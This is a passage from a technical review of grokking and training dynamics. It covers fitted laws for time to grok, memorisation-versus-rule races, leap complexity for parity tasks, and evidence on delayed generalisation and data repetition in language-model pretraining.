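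This picture omits the normalisation steps in language models, which remove the effect of the internal vectors' length. Shrinking the weights that feed directly into such a step leaves the output almost unchanged, but each later update then changes the direction of those weights more. For these parts of the network, weight decay acts partly like a higher learning rate, and its effect may have little to do with a preference for small weights.

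Repeated data bring language models closer to the conditions of the grokking experiments. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied this situation by fixing the amount of text but not the computing power, and found that the best weight decay was 30 times as strong as standard practice. With λ = 3 in the example above, an update would lose 99 per cent of its effect in about 5,000 steps, so a memorised passage would fade unless it kept appearing in the training data.

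The better loss on unseen text could come from a late change to more general circuits, as in grokking, or from weaker memorisation throughout training. The final loss isn't enough to tell which, so researchers would have to save copies of models during training with weak and strong decay, and check whether particular circuits form later, or only under strong decay.

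## How much data and training a transition takes

Weight decay is one of the settings that affect how long a network takes to grok. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) varied weight decay together with the amount of data, the learning rate and the network size, and fitted a formula to the results.

### A fitted law for the time to grok

Kataria trained networks with two hidden layers and no attention on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, using AdamW and 384 combinations of settings. Each run lasted up to 150,000 steps, and every step used all the training pairs, so one step was also one pass through the data. Of the 356 runs that didn't break down, 297 reached 95 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs. A linear regression on the logarithms of the settings gave, for those 297 runs,

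T ∝ D^(−2.04) λ^(−0.64) η^(−0.50) H^(−0.27).

T is the number of steps from the start of training until the network reaches 95 per cent, D is the fraction of all possible pairs in the training set, η is the learning rate and H is the width of the hidden layers. In this fit, the four settings account for 73 per cent of the variation in log T (R² = 0.73). Letting the settings interact raises R² to 0.82.

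The last two columns below are calculated from the exponents.

| Setting | Range tested | Speed-up from doubling it | Speed-up across the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of pairs, D | 0.3 to 0.97 | 4.1 times | 11 times |
| Weight decay, λ | 0.1 to 3.0 | 1.6 times | 9 times |
| Learning rate, η | 0.001 to 0.03 | 1.4 times | 5 times |
| Width, H | 128 to 512 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |

If a network trained on 30 per cent of the pairs needs 10,000 steps, one trained on 60 per cent should need about 2,400. Each step handles twice as many pairs, so total computation falls by only about half, but the network sees each pair about a quarter as many times. The data cannot be doubled again, because 60 per cent is already more than half of the table.

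Kataria concludes that data matters far more than the other settings. The exponents exaggerate the difference, because the experiment varied dataset size D only threefold, but weight decay λ and learning rate η thirtyfold. Across those ranges, data and weight decay had similar effects. Wider networks needed slightly fewer steps, but doubling the width roughly quadrupled the computation per step, so wider networks used more computation to reach the same point.

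The fit leaves out the 59 runs that never reached 95 per cent. Many of them had weak weight decay, where fewer than 60 per cent of runs grokked, so the exponent probably understates the effect of λ. Kataria also fitted a model that can include unfinished runs, and each setting's effect had the same direction as before. Kataria conjectures from the failures that memorised answers are permanently stable when λ is below about 1.0. But in one of the experiment's own configurations, with λ = 0.1, all five networks grokked, after about 13,000 steps on average.

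### Why the exponents differ between experiments

T is the total number of steps from the start of training, including those spent fitting the training pairs. This makes the effect of weight decay look weaker than it does when only the delay between fitting and grokking is measured. When Truong and colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 1.0, the delay shrank by a factor of 12 but the total number of steps by only a factor of 6. Those figures correspond to exponents of about −1.1 and −0.8.

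Estimates of the learning rate's effect are harder to reconcile. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives a delay inversely proportional to both λ and η for small transformers trained with AdamW, so the exponent for η is −1, compared with Kataria's −0.5. Truong and colleagues' transformers took 57 times as long to make the transition when the learning rate was cut tenfold, which implies an exponent of about −1.8. These exponents all come from small networks learning modular arithmetic, so they are a poor guide to language models.

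Theory supports the direction of the two largest effects. According to *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), weight decay acts as a learning rate for the features, and extra examples speed up feature learning by reducing noise.

Even within modular addition, the law fails when data are scarce. Nanda and colleagues' transformer learned the rule after roughly 10,000 passes over 30 per cent of the sums. With 12 per cent, an exponent of −2.04 predicts about 65,000 passes, but Varma and colleagues' network, trained on that fraction, needed 18 million. The set-ups differ, but hardly by enough to explain a nearly 300-fold gap. Their dataset was only slightly above the critical size below which memorising is more efficient than the rule, and a power law in D has no such threshold.

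### Networks that learn the rule first

Grokking occurs only if a network memorises its training data before it finds the rule. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat this as a race between memorising and finding the rule. They trained two-layer transformers on half of a division table with p numbers, where p is prime, and recorded how many passes through the training data the networks needed to get 99 per cent of the unseen half right. To time memorisation separately, they trained the same networks on random answers that carried the same amount of information.

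Larger networks memorised much faster. Song and Ye estimate that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per weight, and the time to memorise grew exponentially with the share of this capacity that the answers would fill. The time to learn the rule also fell as networks grew, but less steeply. For p = 113, their fitted formulas give these values:

| Weights | Passes to learn the rule | Passes to memorise random answers |
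|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 170 | 880 |
| 400,000 | 57 | 25 |

The smaller network should learn the rule before it has time to memorise, even though it could store every answer, while the larger one should memorise first and grok later. Across ten primes, the size at which memorising and learning the rule took equal time was closely related to the size at which networks began to grok from all ten random starts. This consistent grokking began in networks about a third smaller than predicted, possibly because the runs that measured the time to learn the rule also included some memorising.

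A bigger table takes longer to memorise, and it also gives the network more evidence for the rule. Song and Ye's formulas therefore predict that above a prime of about 168, no network of any size will grok consistently. They tested larger primes and found five cases of consistent grokking between 173 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. So besides shortening the wait, plentiful data can remove the late transition altogether, because the network goes straight to the general solution.

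Song and Ye had to recalibrate their formulas for each training setting. They also found that size matters much more than Kataria did. Doubling the width of one of their transformers roughly quadruples the number of weights, which should make it learn the rule nearly five times as fast. In Kataria's networks, doubling the width made learning only 1.2 times as fast.

### Transitions that take too long to see

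Networks usually learn the rule for modular arithmetic within a practical number of training steps. Parity tasks, which ask whether an even or odd number of a few hidden bits are on, are harder. With each bit written as 1 or −1, the answer is the product of the hidden bits. If there are four, knowing any three gives no information about the answer, so a network can't lower its loss by finding them one at a time.

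Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this kind of difficulty with a number they call the leap. Any function of bits is a sum of products of those bits. Imagine building up the sum one product at a time, in whatever order keeps the largest number of new bits introduced at any stage as small as possible. That number is the leap. Some examples with four hidden bits are

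- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, with a leap of 1,
- z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, with a leap of 2,
- z₁z₂z₃z₄, with a leap of 4.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a fully connected network that sees a fresh example at every step needs about d^(leap − 1) steps to learn almost any function of a few hidden inputs, where d is the total number of inputs, and never fewer than about d. Each step takes time proportional to d, so the total time is about d^leap, or d² when the leap is 1. With d = 100, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, this gives:

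| Leap | Steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

With 1,000 inputs, a leap of 4 would take a billion steps.

The exponent comes from the size of the signal at the start of training. For a product of k hidden bits, the gradient's correlation with each bit is about d^(−(k−1)/2). With k = 4 and d = 100, that is 0.001. Detecting a signal of that size in noise of size 1 takes roughly 1/0.001² = 1,000,000 examples.

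In a linear network, a component that takes a long time to learn lowers the loss only a little. This is not true of parity. Learning the product of four bits removes all of the network's error, yet the network may spend a million steps near its initial loss.

An easy solution can also make a later transition possible. Adding the term z₁z₂ to the four-bit product cuts the predicted number of steps from a million to about 100, because once the network has found the first two bits, it has only two left to find. An early solution helps in this way when the later one reuses its features, which doesn't happen with symbol counting in Edelman and colleagues' Markov chains.

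### What Abbe and colleagues proved

The conjecture covers ordinary training on binary inputs, but the proofs apply only to two-layer networks with smooth units and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Training adjusts the first layer before the second, and an extra operation keeps the weights from growing too large. In this setting, Abbe and colleagues proved that the first layer finds the hidden inputs of certain polynomials in about the predicted number of steps. For simple products, they also proved that the second layer can then fit the target. If training of the first layer stops too early, even the best possible second layer does almost no better than a constant guess.

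The experiment used ordinary training on a network with 300 hidden neurons and 100 input bits. The target was the sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing all the bits of the one before. The test error fell in steps, with plateaus that roughly matched the leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits.

While the loss is flat in these tasks, training is making gradual progress rather than searching at random. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that several kinds of network learn parity abruptly, and showed that gradient descent gradually increases the weight on the relevant inputs before the loss or error rate visibly falls. Nanda and colleagues found similar hidden progress in the addition network.

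The step counts above also assume that the network never sees an example twice. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) proves that training on the same batch just twice lets gradient descent learn many functions that it could not learn in the same time with fresh batches, though some symmetric functions remain hard. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reusing examples reduces the number needed to about d^(leap/2). For a leap of 4 and 100 inputs, that would be 10,000 examples instead of a million.

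### Claims of grokking in language-model pretraining

Developers usually train large language models on most of their text only once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking under these conditions in OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model whose induction heads changed places during training. At ten evenly spaced checkpoints, they compared two measurements in each of four areas: mathematics, code, common sense and a specialist scientific subject.

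Li and colleagues measured the loss on 10,000 passages from the training data, and counted a passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They also measured accuracy on benchmark questions. A model that has only learned to continue text doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they first gave each copy light instruction training with LoRA, which adjusts a small number of added weights.

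Benchmark accuracy began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised many passages, and the lag was longer for mathematics and code. Li and colleagues grouped passages by when the model memorised them, and questions by when it began to answer them correctly and continued to do so. They then paired each group of passages with a group of questions on similar content. In the pairs they show, the loss on the passages levelled off well before accuracy on the questions jumped. They call this local grokking, and say that grokking in which most data go through the change together "cannot be found in LLM pretraining".

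This is quite far from grokking in the original sense. The addition network saw the same sums thousands of times and got them right while failing on other sums from the same table. OLMoE may have predicted a passage accurately before training on it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so a low loss can itself be a sign of generalising. Answering the benchmark questions is also a different task from predicting the passages. Solving a mathematics problem is harder than continuing a mathematical web page, so a model would probably learn to do it later even if it never memorised anything.

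The grouping also creates part of the pattern. If a group contains only questions the model began to answer correctly at a certain point, the group's accuracy has to jump there. The grouping doesn't guarantee the delay between a jump and the levelling-off of the paired passages, but that delay depends on whether text similarity is a good guide to which passages taught the model to answer which questions.

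Li and colleagues' evidence about the inside of the model is more useful. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many expert subnetworks in every layer. After the loss on a group of passages had settled, the routes that different passages took through the model kept becoming more alike, especially in the early layers. The similarity of these routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.93 to 0.98 in absolute value. A strong correlation is not surprising, since both changed steadily over at most ten checkpoints of one model. The result is good evidence that a model can keep reorganising itself while its loss on particular text is flat, but it doesn't show a general circuit replacing a memorising one.

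### A closer test with grammar

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticise the OLMoE study for using LoRA and for having no held-out examples of the same task. They trained language models with 35 to 130 million weights for 2,000 steps and tested whether the models preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "The students perform" to "The student perform".

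They split the sentence pairs by whether the key phrase, in either its right or its wrong form, appeared word for word in the training text. In nearly all the runs they analysed, the main model reached 80 per cent accuracy on the pairs whose phrase had appeared 100 to 900 steps before it did so on the others. Lags this large were rare when they split the pairs at random into groups of the same sizes.

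The comparison is closer to the original one because both groups test the same rule. However, Muckatira and colleagues counted a phrase as familiar if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so the model may have been trained on some of these phrases only after it already got them right. Phrases that occur in web text also tend to contain more common words, which could make them easier even without exposure to the exact phrase. Dividing the pairs at random doesn't rule this out.

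The five grammatical patterns they analysed came from 67 candidates. Among other exclusions, they removed patterns that the models learned too early or not well enough, and they dropped a sixth eligible pattern because it showed no lag. The overall training loss fell smoothly throughout, with no plateau after the models had fitted their data. The study supports the modest claim that models follow a rule in familiar phrases before they follow it more generally. It is still unclear whether the later ability replaces stored phrases or develops from them.

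### Many passes over the same text

If repetition is what makes grokking possible, training a language model on the same text many times might be expected to produce it. So far, studies of such training have mostly measured a growing cost. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million weights for between 1 and 16 passes over web text, and compared each one with a model that had read the same total amount of fresh text. The extra loss was about

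0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1)N/U.

R is the number of passes, N the number of weights and U the number of different tokens. The loss is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text. For a model with 400 million weights and 1 billion different tokens, the loss penalty is about 0.025 bits per byte for four passes and about 0.14 for sixteen. With 2 billion different tokens, the penalty for sixteen passes would be only about 0.07.

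A second pass over the same text helped nearly as much as fresh text, but later passes helped less. Chai and Xiong estimate that repeated tokens are, on average, half as useful as fresh ones after about 2.7 × (tokens per weight)^0.24 passes, where the token count includes repeats. This is between five and six passes at 20 tokens per weight and about ten at 300. About a quarter of the models they could check did worse after repeated passes than a model of the same size trained on the same text once.

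Weight decay reduces the harm from repeating data. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1 billion weights for up to 16 passes. Each extra pass did more harm than the one before, but raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the harm from repetition by about 70 per cent. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that the usual λ of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting in ordinary language models, and that results improved steadily up to the highest value tried, 0.5.

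Lovelace and colleagues' formula, in which the harm from repetition only grows, also fitted earlier runs of up to 64 passes better than previous formulas did. This gives no sign of a late recovery like the one in grokking. But 64 passes is far fewer than the thousands the addition network needed. These studies also compare final losses from separate runs, and a small circuit could change without noticeably affecting the average loss over all text.

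Repetition can work better after pretraining. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when developers fine-tune a model on long worked solutions, repeating a smaller set can help more than adding new examples. A model that already has the relevant abilities may benefit more from practice in using them than from further information, so this result is weak evidence about how long a new latent model takes to form.

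### Steps, tokens, repeats and diversity

The best measure of training length depends on what limits the transition. For a small table of sums, the fraction of the table in the training set matters most at first, because it affects whether the rule has a lower loss than memorising. Once the training set has enough sums, the number of steps matters, along with the learning rate and weight decay. The total number of examples processed is a poor measure here, because 10,000 passes over 3,000 sums and 3,000 passes over 10,000 sums process the same number but can end in different solutions.

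That fraction has no equivalent in language, because there is no finite table of possible texts for a model to see 30 per cent of. Kataria's exponent of −2.04 therefore can't predict what happens when developers double a training set of web pages. In a single pass through the data, the number of steps and the number of different tokens also rise together, so such a run can't show which caused a change. Neither count alone is enough to predict when induction heads form, because the number of steps or tokens they need depends on the batch size.

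For text that a model reads once, a better starting point is how often the new solution improves predictions, which seemed to affect whether Aoyama and colleagues' small models formed induction heads. The diversity of the data can matter as much as the quantity. More varied data tends to favour the more general solution, which may be the early or the late one. A greater variety of tasks helped preserve the early solution in Carroll and colleagues' regression transformers, whereas a larger table of sums favours the late one.

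The effect of repeating text depends on the number of passes, the number of different tokens per weight, and the order of the repeats. Chai and Xiong found that repeating one portion of the data several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, with the same number of passes, different tokens and weights. Spreading the repeats over more of the data also gave a lower loss than concentrating them on a few samples.

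Leap complexity comes closest to a rule that could apply across these cases, because it concerns the structure of the solution rather than the size of a particular dataset. A network should learn a better predictor much sooner when each part of the predictor helps a little than when the parts are useless until the network has them all. To apply this to a language model, researchers would have to know which parts the better predictor needs and which the model already has, and they rarely know this before the transition.
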